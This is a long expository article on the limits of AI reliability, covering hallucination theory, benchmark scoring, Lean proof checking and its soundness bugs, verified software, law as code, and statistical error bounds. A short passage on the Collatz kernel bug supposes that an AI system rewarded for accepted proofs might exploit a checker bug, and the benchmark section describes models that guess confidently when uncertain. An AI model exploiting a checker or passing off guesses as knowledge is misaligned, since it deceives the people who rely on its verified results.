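Even a model that has seen every relevant fact needs memory to store them. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) treat this as a problem of recognising a short list of facts among a vast number of plausible falsehoods. They show that a system that accepts every fact and a share ε of the falsehoods needs log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact, in the limit where facts are a vanishing share of the total.

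| Falsehoods accepted | Memory needed per fact |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 bits |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 bits |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 19.9 bits |

Each halving of the error rate requires another bit of memory per fact, and in this limit no finite amount of memory brings the rate to zero. Guo and Li prove that under the usual training objective, the best strategy for a model short of memory is to be highly confident about every fact and equally confident about some falsehoods, rather than to forget some facts or become less confident about all of them. They found this tendency in small models trained on random strings and in larger ones trained on real book numbers (ISBNs). Their analysis also explains that giving a model documents to search helps because the facts no longer have to fit in its memory.

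### Why guessing survives later training

Kalai and colleagues think a finished system can avoid errors, and one of their headings reads "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models." Their example of an error-free system is a database of questions and answers combined with a calculator. It answers what it can look up or compute and responds "I don't know" to everything else. Their bound implies that such a system must be badly calibrated as a model of its training text, but this need not concern its users. Later training could in principle push a language model towards the same behaviour.

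In practice, models have often answered when they didn't know. DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues blame the way developers score models for encouraging hallucinations. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can gain a point and never loses one. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that the tests set the wrong incentives, though they don't directly cause hallucinations. The later version of the paper, published in *Nature* in 2026, is titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

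Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. On the remaining 30, one abstains and the other guesses, getting 6 right and 24 wrong. The guesser scores 76 and the abstainer 70, so a developer who chooses by score picks the model that makes 24 errors over the one that makes none.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating in each question how confident the model should be before answering. For a confidence threshold *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At a 90% threshold, the penalty is 0.9/0.1, or 9 points. A model with confidence *c* then has an expected score of *c* − 9(1 − *c*), or 10*c* − 9, which is positive only when *c* is above 90%.

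| Chance the answer is right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, 9-point penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.50 | −4.0 |
| 80% | 0.80 | −1.0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.9 |

Under this scoring, the guesser in the invented example falls to 76 − 216, or −140, while the abstainer still scores 70.

A 90% threshold is still far too low for a long document. A 100-claim report needs an error rate of one in 10,000, which would require a threshold of 99.99% and a penalty of 9,999 points. The scheme also depends on the model's confidence being accurate. A model that is 99.999% confident in a false date will give that date even at a 99.99% threshold. Choosing a threshold that guarantees a particular error rate requires statistical methods as well as a scoring rule.

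Giving the model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess. When the search finds nothing useful, guessing still scores better on an ordinary test than admitting ignorance.

### Valid output and complete output

A system that abstains makes fewer false statements but leaves more out. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan studied a related problem in 2024. A learner sees an endless series of valid strings from an unknown language, which it knows is on a list of candidates, and must produce new valid strings. Nobody tells it when a string is invalid. Researchers had known for decades that for many lists, no learner can work out which language it is seeing. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that, for any list of candidates, the learner can still reach a point after which every string it produces is valid.

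A learner can avoid errors by producing only strings that must be valid given the examples it has seen. Suppose the valid strings are the multiples of some unknown whole number, and the learner has seen only 12. The unknown number could be 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12. The learner can safely produce 24, 36 and 48, because they are valid in every case. But 18 is valid only if the number is 1, 2, 3 or 6, so a learner that refuses to risk an error has to leave it out, even though it may well be valid.

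In this example more data would eventually reveal the number, but in harder cases the conflict remains. Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas analysed it in 2025. Kalai and colleagues summarise this work as showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

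The two failures loosely resemble errors of commission and omission. The resemblance is only loose because the theorems cover everything a system could ever produce, and a single brief doesn't need to contain every valid legal argument. The theorems still give a reason not to judge a system by its false statements alone, since a system can avoid those by covering less.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies learners that may go on making errors forever, as long as their error rate stays below a given limit. For some collections of languages, no learner can keep the number of errors finite, but one can bring the error rate down to zero. Suzuki and colleagues drew the same distinction between number and rate. Other collections require higher rates, and for some of them no rate below 100% is possible. The collections in this last group must be too large to write out even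 as an infinite list, because Kleinberg and Mullainathan's result covers every collection that can be listed that way. It isn't clear that any field of professional knowledge resembles them.

### A broader claim of impossibility

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) describes a model's answer as the outcome of an auction in which the model's internal parts, each containing some knowledge, compete to shape the answer. Ideally, the process would report that knowledge truthfully, add no confidence beyond what the parts supplied, keep every relevant part involved, and give the best answer the knowledge supports. Karpowicz proves that no process can meet all four conditions when the parts compete over a fact they share.

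The title overstates the theorems. Karpowicz states that the limit is conditional and doesn't show that every model or every query must fail. In the paper, "hallucination" also means excess confidence, and an overconfident answer can be correct. In the version of the theorem closest to real language models, the amount of excess confidence depends on how the analyst divides the model into parts, even though the division doesn't affect the model's output. That amount therefore can't be a lower limit on how often the output is wrong.

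Karpowicz's distinction between support and truth is more useful in practice. An answer is supported if it stays within a given body of evidence. This depends only on the answer and the evidence, and under some conditions a program can check it. A supported answer can still be false if the evidence is false. Karpowicz also cites a 2025 proof by Karbasi and colleagues that no automatic detector can learn to spot hallucinations from correct examples alone, but that one can if experts also supply labelled errors.

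### Abstention and narrow domains

The diagonal argument relies on a truth function constructed to make the models err, but some ordinary mathematical questions also make errors unavoidable. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop running. Any AI system that must answer yes or no to all such questions will therefore get some of them wrong.

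Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, examines how much a system can answer if it may also abstain. In a standard formal theory of arithmetic, some statements have a proof, some have a disproof, and some have neither. No program that always finishes can say yes to every provable statement and no to every disprovable one, whatever it does with the rest. A program could search through all possible proofs and disproofs until it found one, but on a statement with neither it would search forever, and the user would never know whether to keep waiting. A system that always finishes and never errs must therefore abstain on some statements that have a proof or a disproof.

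The obstacle disappears in some narrower domains. In Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, an algorithm can settle every statement correctly. Xu and colleagues still list it among the problems that language models will get wrong, because the time needed grows so fast with a statement's length that no existing model could settle the long ones. Both claims are correct, but a program could still avoid all errors by settling the short statements and abstaining on the long ones. Imamura adds that the existence of such an algorithm does not establish whether a language model will follow it.

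The theorems rule out an AI system that answers every question in every domain and is never wrong, but few professionals need one. A law firm could benefit greatly from a system that checked filing deadlines without error and passed everything else to a lawyer, provided that someone had written the rules down correctly and completely. The theorems also don't prevent a general system from having an error rate low enough for a particular job. They give numerical lower limits only for base models answering questions about facts that follow no pattern, so the error rate of a finished system doing professional work has to be measured.

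## Machine-checked proof and what it leaves unchecked

A language model that makes mistakes can still contribute to error-free work if something else rejects everything it gets wrong. Mathematics comes closest to having such a filter. Proof assistants, such as Lean, are programs that check every step of a proof written in a formal language. Philosophers disagree about what kind of knowledge a computer proof gives, but hardly anyone disputes that proof assistants provide the most thorough check available.

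### One theorem from start to finish

Here is a Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem sum_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ m, a = 2 * m) (hb : ∃ n, b = 2 * n) :
    ∃ k, a + b = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by rw [hm, hn, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first three lines are the formal statement. The symbol ∃ means "there exists", so the assumptions are that *a* is twice some whole number and that *b* is too. The conclusion is that *a* + *b* is twice some number *k*. The proof comes after the word "by":

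1. The two "obtain" lines name the halves *m* and *n*, so that *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n*.
2. The last line offers *m* + *n* as the number *k*. It now has to establish that *a* + *b* = 2(*m* + *n*).
3. The "rw" command, short for "rewrite", replaces *a* with 2*m* and *b* with 2*n*, then multiplies out the right-hand side. Both sides become 2*m* + 2*n*.
4. Lean assembles all this into a complete proof with no steps left out and passes it to the kernel, a fairly small program that checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules.

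The kernel works by checking types. In many programming languages, a function that expects a number won't accept text, because text has the wrong type. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as a value of that type. A proof of this theorem is a function that takes two numbers, with evidence that each is even, and returns *k* with evidence that their sum is 2*k*. The proof is valid if its type matches the theorem's statement.

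If the author had instead offered *m* × *n* as *k*, the proof would need 2*m* + 2*n* to equal 2*mn*, which is false when *m* and *n* are both 1. No valid steps could prove that equality in general, so Lean would report an error.

### Why the author's reliability stops mattering

The kernel checks only the finished proof, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a language model wrote it. A bug in a command like "rw" normally produces a proof that the kernel rejects. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, present formal proof as a remedy for the unreliability that limits language models in mathematics. A model that fails 999 times and succeeds once has still produced a valid proof. Its failures use computing time and leave some problems unsolved, but they don't add errors to the accepted results.

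Review by other language models gives much weaker protection. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 55 years. Twelve rounds of checking by leading models found no error in an early draft. Another AI-based checker, OSVerify, then found an error that affected three places in the proof.

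### Kernels and axioms

A user of a proof assistant such as Lean still has to trust a few things. Most Lean proofs rely on three standard axioms, which the system accepts without proof. An author can add others, and a false one could make anything provable. An author can also write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. A program can easily list the axioms and find each "sorry".

Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, may itself contain a bug. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture, which remains open, is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it's even, or triple it and add one when it's odd, you will eventually reach 1. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* that the kernel skipped a check on certain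 complicated definitions. An invalid expression hidden in one of them could lead to a proof of "False", from which any statement follows. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of receiving a short example of the bug.

Kumar's proof also passed nanoda, an independently written checker. The copy used was a week out of date and had a bug, unrelated to the first checker's, that nanoda's developers had already fixed. Using two checkers still helped, since passing both required exploiting two different bugs, but both checkers have to be up to date.

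Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026 report another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, the notes for version 4.33.0 listed twelve changes to the kernel and related code, including five described as fixes for soundness problems, meaning faults that could let a false theorem through. Two of the five affected even users of comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking untrusted proofs. Bugs outside the kernel can mislead people too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean displaying a nonsensical proof as checked because of a fault in a function that cuts up strings of text. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post about the Collatz case, notes that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

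The Collatz bug could not have corrupted an ordinary proof by accident, because reaching it required a program that bypassed Lean's normal checks and sent a definition straight to the kernel. That is less reassuring when an AI system writes the proof, since a system rewarded for getting proofs accepted might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. But a kernel bug is easier to recover from than a referee's mistake, because once developers have fixed it, anyone can recheck the old proofs and see which fail.

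### Provable statements with the wrong meaning

Even a perfect kernel would check only that a proof establishes the formal statement. The largest gap machine checking leaves is whether that statement matches the claim people care about, which someone still has to decide.

Goldbach's conjecture, open since 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone might mistakenly formalise it as the statement that for every even number *n* above 2, there are numbers *p* and *q* such that **if** *p* and *q* are both prime, **then** *n* = *p* + *q*. The mistake is easy to miss, but it makes the statement trivial to prove. When *p* is 4, the "if" part is false because 4 isn't prime, and in standard logic a conditional with a false "if" part is true. The kernel would correctly accept this proof, which establishes nothing about primes. The correct formalisation requires that *p*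 and *q* are prime **and** that *n* = *p* + *q*.

Definitions cause similar trouble. In Lean's natural numbers, 3 − 5 equals 0 because there are no negative numbers, and 1 divided by 0 is also 0. These conventions are convenient, but someone who forgets them can state a theorem about the wrong quantity.

Specialists make such mistakes quite often. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) formalised 50 theorems from a leading journal by hand and reviewed the results. It then used language models to look for mistakes in the formal statements, and the researchers checked the models' findings themselves.

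| Result of the audit | Theorems |
| --- | --- |
| No mathematically significant problem | 32 |
| Mistake in the formal statement | 11 |
| Assumption missing from the published paper, making its theorem false as written | 7 |

The missing assumptions were mostly trivial. But 11 mistakes in 50 statements is an error rate of 22%, after human review, in work whose only purpose was to get the statements right. A larger collection, FormalConjectures, held 3,604 formal statements in early October 2026 and had received 511 fixes for misformalisation. Fewer than 511 statements may have been faulty, because some may have needed more than one fix.

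Formalisation still makes a reviewer's job much easier when the statement is short. Fermat's Last Theorem takes a line to state and well over a hundred pages to prove. A reader who trusts the kernel only has to check that line and the definitions behind it. A suspiciously easy proof is also a useful warning, as in the Goldbach example.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, largely written by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant.

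About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors. In August, it had published ten results, each with a Lean proof, and it took responsibility for the correctness of those proofs in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

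The first errors emerged within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. It also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Infobae's later article credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems.

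Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but the share with errors could be higher. Fakti reports that, according to a company representative, OpenAI published about half of the results without full verification. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) examined 38 of the 372 families for reusable ideas but did not certify the proofs.

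Poor writing slows this work down. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on major problems. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes, and outside experts confirmed them. The main conclusions survived revision, so a reader who wanted only those would have been fine, but someone building on a faulty step might not have been.

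### When the checked proof is not the written one

Even a paper that comes with a Lean proof can contain errors. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up" in finite time. It published a paper and a Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that they didn't match.

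One of the paper's lemmas limits how large the derivatives of a function can be, using up to four further derivatives of another function. The corresponding Lean theorem uses five. A bound that needs fewer derivatives is stronger, so the Lean theorem doesn't establish the paper's version. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean code differ in both a bound and the argument for it. Bastounis and his co-authors accept that the Lean code verifies the main theorem and make no claim about whether the written proof is correct, but they argue that the paper still needs ordinary peer review. OpenAI replies in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

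In a smaller example, Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, along with a bad proof that factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0, that product is −1, while the original expression is 1. When they asked ChatGPT to write the proof in Lean, it used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a valid proof. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof could easily conclude that the original argument was sound.

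Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Like the diagonal argument, this result concerns the worst case. It rules out a perfect general translator, but people can still compare one paper with one formal proof, as they did.

### The record of verified software

Programmers have used formal proof for longer than AI companies have, so verified software has a longer track record. CompCert is a compiler that translates C programs into processor instructions. Its developers, led by Xavier Leroy, used a proof assistant to prove that the main stages of translation preserve a program's meaning.

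In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues published the results of testing C compilers with randomly generated programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years, they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs or silently produced wrong code.

CompCert had bugs too, but not in the parts that the proof covered. Some were in the early stages of translation, which its developers hadn't yet verified. Another came from the formal description of a processor, which put no limit on the size of a number that has to fit in 16 bits. After the developers fixed these bugs, random testing that used about six years of processor time found no more cases of wrong code. Such testing can't prove that none remained, but it had found wrong-code bugs in all the other compilers.

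In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, which keep data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results.

| Where the bug was | Bugs |
| --- | --- |
| Unverified code connecting the system to the network, files and operating system | 11 |
| The specification, which describes what the system should do | 3 |
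| The tools that carried out the verification | 2 |

They found no bugs in the verified protocols, which are the hardest part of such systems to get right. The proofs worked, but some of their assumptions about the surrounding software were false. Verification tools can also fail because of bugs in the programs they rely on. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a misplaced check in one such program, which settles logical questions for other tools, and warns that the bug could have invalidated proofs about cryptographic software.

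### Law written as code

Tax law suits the same treatment because much of it consists of definitions, thresholds and arithmetic. In 2021, Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko introduced Catala, a programming language for writing such law as code. Lawyers and programmers work through a statute together and put each piece of code next to the passage it translates.

Statutes often give a general rule first and its exceptions later. Section 121 of the US tax code, for example, lets people who sell their main home exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from their income, and a later paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for many married couples. The programming language Catala lets programmers keep this structure by marking the second rule as an exception to the first. If two conflicting exceptions apply and nobody has specified which takes priority, the program reports a conflict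 instead of picking one. Merigoux and his co-authors used a proof assistant to show that a central step in turning Catala into ordinary code preserves its meaning. When they wrote the French family benefit rules in Catala, they found a bug in the official implementation.

But they didn't prove that the code matched the statute. Lawyers have to judge that by comparing the two, just as mathematicians have to compare a formal theorem with the claim it is meant to express. Someone also has to supply the facts. A program can apply the $250,000 limit correctly and still give the wrong answer if the seller's "main home" was a holiday house.

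Other legal questions leave much less for a program to check. Whether a driver took "reasonable care" depends on the circumstances, and no statute lists them all. A lawyer could write a definition and prove that the driver met it, but the two sides would then argue in court about the definition.

### How far verification can spread

In *Mathematical Proof Between Generations*, Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues argue that mathematicians define proof one way in theory but use it another way in practice, which endangers mathematics' status as an exact science. Proofs are also becoming too complicated for people to follow. Bayer and colleagues think wider use of proof assistants could bring theory and practice back together.

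The time needed to write machine-checked proofs used to be a strong objection to them. In 2008, the mathematician Thomas Hales estimated that turning one page of textbook mathematics into machine-checked form took about a week. AI has made this objection much weaker. By October 2026, an AI system called Axiom Prover had produced formal proofs of 40 of the 50 *Annals* theorems.

An objection from 1979 has become more relevant. Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues read it, discuss it and use it in their own work. They expected proofs about software to be too long and dull for anyone to do this. Bayer and colleagues could reply that a kernel checks every step, however long or dull the proof is. That is a good answer for the validity of the steps, but it doesn't help much with the choice of statement, which people still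 have to read and where the mistakes in the *Annals* project occurred.

Some researchers want to use proof well beyond mathematics and software. David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers of powerful AI should write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a specification of acceptable outcomes, then prove that the AI's behaviour meets the specification within the model. They accept that the model will be imperfect and must account for its own uncertainty. Andrew Dickson objected the same year that a proof applies only to the symbols in the model, and that nobody has models of biology or human behaviour accurate enough to support strong guarantees about the real world.

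Medicine illustrates Dickson's point. A proof assistant can confirm that a dose follows from a patient's weight and a dosing rule, which is useful because people get such calculations wrong. It can't confirm that the nurse recorded the right weight or that the rule suits this patient. A diagnosis of pneumonia rests on someone's reading of an X-ray and on studies of other patients, which can at best show that the diagnosis is probable.

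New facts can also overturn medical and legal conclusions. Adding an assumption does not undo a proof, but "give this patient penicillin" stops being good advice if the patient turns out to be allergic to it. A formal rule can require an entry for allergies, which turns a possible omission into a closed question, much like the fact lists that helped language models check clinical notes. This works only for omissions the rule's author thought of. Even then, the kernel would accept "no allergies" as a premise even if it was false, so the reliability of the advice would depend on how often such entries are wrong.

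## Statistical bounds on error from sampling, abstention and repetition

A hospital can estimate how many of its allergy records are wrong by checking a random sample, but it can't prove that they are all correct. The same method works for an AI system's output whenever someone can tell right answers from wrong ones. A developer can lower the error rate by having the system withhold doubtful answers, or by running it several times and comparing the results. Statistics can quantify how much each of these helps, but only under assumptions that often don't hold in professional work.

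### The rule of three

Suppose a reviewer checks *n* randomly chosen claims and finds no errors. If a share *p* of all claims is wrong, the chance of drawing such a clean sample is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The error rate could still be above zero, so the reviewer needs to know how high it could be before a clean sample becomes hard to believe. Statisticians usually draw the line at a 5% chance:

1. Set (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.
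2. Take natural logarithms, which gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3.
3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a sample of *n* items contains no errors, 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound on the true error rate. At any higher rate, fewer than one sample of that size in 20 would contain no errors.

| Items checked, no errors found | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
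| --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Showing that a system meets the one-in-10,000 standard for a 100-claim report takes about 30,000 checks with no errors. At five minutes per check, that is 2,500 hours. If the reviewer finds one error in *n* checks, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and meeting the same standard takes about 47,000 checks.

A firm that cares about whole reports can check 300 of them from start to finish, which still means checking 30,000 claims. If every report is clean, the firm can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 1% of reports contain an error. This doesn't require assuming that errors within a report are independent, and the firm can also count omissions if reviewers look for them.

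The bound holds only if the sample is random, the system is the same version doing the same kind of work as it will do later, and the reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer misses half of the errors, the bound rises to 6/*n*.

### Why testing can't show very high reliability

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines software that controls aircraft and nuclear reactors. Such software may be allowed as little as a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this standard would fail about once every ten billion hours, so testers would expect to wait over a million years for a single copy to fail, or 114 years for the first failure among 10,000 copies running at once.

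Fixing bugs as they are found doesn't shorten testing enough. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% between the removal of the first bug and the sixth. Butler and Finelli calculated that if this trend continued, the program would meet the standard after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

They allowed one exception, for a system that receives only one input a day. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing such a system could take little more than a year. Many professional tools are closer to this case than to flight control, because a law firm's software receives far fewer inputs than an aircraft's computer. But the calculation leaves out the time needed to decide whether each answer is right, which in professional work is nearly all of the testing time.

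Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* similarly concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can scientifically justify are "relatively modest". These levels are still useful. A firm can show an error rate below one in 1,000 with 3,000 checks that find no errors, which is expensive but possible.

### What a spot check can show about one document

A large sample measures a system, but a professional often has a single document and time to check only part of it. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) works out how much confidence a partial check should give.

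In their main example, the reviewer starts out thinking that the document is equally likely to be sound or to contain a known number of false claims, *f*. The reviewer picks *b* of its *n* claims at random, checks them perfectly, and passes the document if they are all true. A sound document always passes. A bad one passes only if the sample misses every false claim, and the chance of this is

*q* = C(*n* − *f*, *b*) / C(*n*, *b*),

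where C(*n*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* claims from *n*. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a document is sound, given that it passed, is 1/(1 + *q*). The table shows this chance when a bad document contains two false claims, along with the number of checks needed to raise it to 80% or 90%.

| Claims in the document | Chance it is sound after passing 5 checks | Checks needed for 80% | Checks needed for 90% |
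| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 82% | 5 | 7 |
| 20 | 64% | 10 | 13 |
| 40 | 57% | 20 | 27 |
| 80 | 53% | 40 | 53 |

Five clean checks are good evidence about a 10-claim document. For an 80-claim document, they barely raise the reviewer's confidence above the 50% starting point, even though 94% of such documents pass. Padding a document with true claims makes it more likely to pass but makes the pass weaker evidence. To keep the same confidence, the reviewer has to check roughly the same share of a document however long it is.

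The required share is even larger when a bad document has only one false claim. The chance of missing that claim is 1 − *b*/*n*, so reaching an 80% chance that the document is sound requires checking three quarters of it, and reaching 90% requires checking eight ninths. Errors are easier to find when they are common. If a fifth of the claims in a bad 80-claim document are false, a document that passes five checks has about a 76% chance of being sound.

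The confidence needed to accept a document depends on the stakes. Bańka and Chudziak show that accepting it makes sense only if the chance that it is sound is at least *L*/(*V* + *L*), where *V* is the benefit of accepting a sound document and *L* is the harm from accepting a bad one. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the threshold is 90%.

Bańka and Chudziak also tested the formula on documents they assembled from labelled claims in two fact-checking datasets, and the results matched it closely. They built the documents to fit the model, so the match is unsurprising and provides little evidence about real AI-written reports. A reviewer who knows which claims are most likely to be wrong should do better than one who picks at random. But a reviewer who misses errors will do worse, and the method can't find omissions.

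### Answering only above a threshold

An AI system that abstains lowers its error rate by withholding the answers most likely to be wrong. Developers could encourage abstention by changing how they score tests, but it works only if the system's confidence tracks its accuracy. Testers measure this match, called calibration, by grouping answers by stated confidence and counting how many in each group are right. If the system is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the answers it gives at 90% confidence should be correct.

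Suppose a perfectly calibrated system is given 1,000 questions. It assigns 99% confidence to 400 of its answers, 90% to 300, and 60% to the other 300.

| Lowest confidence at which it answers | Questions answered | Expected wrong answers | Error rate per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any | 1,000 | 154 | 15.4% |
| 90% | 700 | 34 | 4.9% |
| 99% | 400 | 4 | 1% |

Reducing the error rate to 1% means leaving 600 questions for someone else. Calibration alone doesn't guarantee that leaving questions unanswered will lower the error rate. A system that gives 85% confidence to every answer and is right 85% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but no confidence threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

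Language models have often been overconfident. *Position* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2024 in which models gave ranges with a stated confidence of 99%, but on average only 65% of the ranges contained the true answer. Newer models may be better calibrated, and developers can correct some of the overconfidence by relabelling. If answers marked 99% turn out to be right 80% of the time, a developer can mark them 80% instead, though the new label is reliable only as long as the questions stay similar.

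### Deleting claims until a target is met

Conformal prediction, a statistical method from the 1990s, can provide a guarantee even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated. In 2024, Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto applied it to long answers from language models by deleting doubtful claims. For a 90% target, the method could work like this:

1. Collect 99 questions of the kind the system will face. Have the model answer them, split the answers into separate claims, and have people mark each claim true or false.
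2. Score every claim for how likely it is to be true. One way is to ask the model the same question repeatedly and count how often the claim reappears.
3. For each answer, find the highest-scoring false claim. Its score is the cut-off that answer needs, because deleting every claim with that score or lower removes all the false ones.
4. Sort the 99 cut-offs from lowest to highest and take the 90th.
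5. In each new answer, delete every claim that scores at or below this cut-off.

What remains of a new answer then has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claims. If the new question comes from the same mix as the other 99, the cut-off needed to remove every false claim from its answer is equally likely to land in any of 100 places in the ranking. In 90 of those places, it is no higher than the cut-off the system uses.

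The guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, but poor scores make the system delete more true claims. In the worst case it deletes everything and still meets the target, so the method limits false claims but not omissions. Mohri and Hashimoto could guarantee 80% to 90% correctness in their tests while keeping most of the original output. Stricter targets require more deletion and more labelled answers, with at least 99 needed for a 99% target and at least 999 for a 99.9% target.

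The guarantee also holds only on average over the sets of labelled answers the developer might have collected. An unlucky set can produce a cut-off that is too low, and the developer won't know.

Deleting a claim can damage an argument if later steps depend on it. Maxon Rubin-Toles and colleagues addressed this in 2025 with a version of the method that tracks these dependencies and keeps a step only if the steps supporting it are also kept.

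### Guarantees that hold only on average

A system can meet a 90% target overall and still fail badly on one type of question. Here is an invented example in which exactly 10% of answers contain a false claim after filtering:

| Type of question | Answers | Answers with a false claim | Error rate per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine | 900 | 36 | 4% |
| Unusual | 100 | 64 | 64% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

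John Cherian, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès showed in 2024 how to extend such guarantees to groups that the developer chooses in advance. The developer has to identify the right groups and have labelled examples from each one. Statisticians have proved that no method can give a useful guarantee for every individual case without further assumptions. More data can reduce this form of the generality problem but not remove it.

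The guarantee can also fail when the mix of questions changes. If unusual questions rise from a tenth of the total to half, the overall error rate in the example jumps from 10% to 34%, even though the system is no worse at either type. A new statute could cause such a shift overnight. The developer then has to collect new labelled answers, and until they are ready, the guarantee applies only to the old mix.

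### Voting among repeated runs

Running a model several times is usually much cheaper than paying experts to label its answers. Suppose each run gives a wrong answer with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the system uses the majority answer from three runs. The majority is wrong if two or three runs are wrong, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³. With a 5% error rate per run, the majority is wrong about 0.7% of the time.

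Now suppose that every run gives the same wrong answer to 2% of the questions. Each run still has an overall error rate of 5%, but only the errors on the other questions are independent between runs.

| Number of runs | Majority wrong, all errors independent | Majority wrong, 2% of questions mislead every run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2.03% |
| 9 | 0.003% | 2.00% |

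No number of extra runs can bring the second column below 2%, because voting removes only the errors that differ between runs. The value of voting therefore depends almost entirely on how many errors the runs share.

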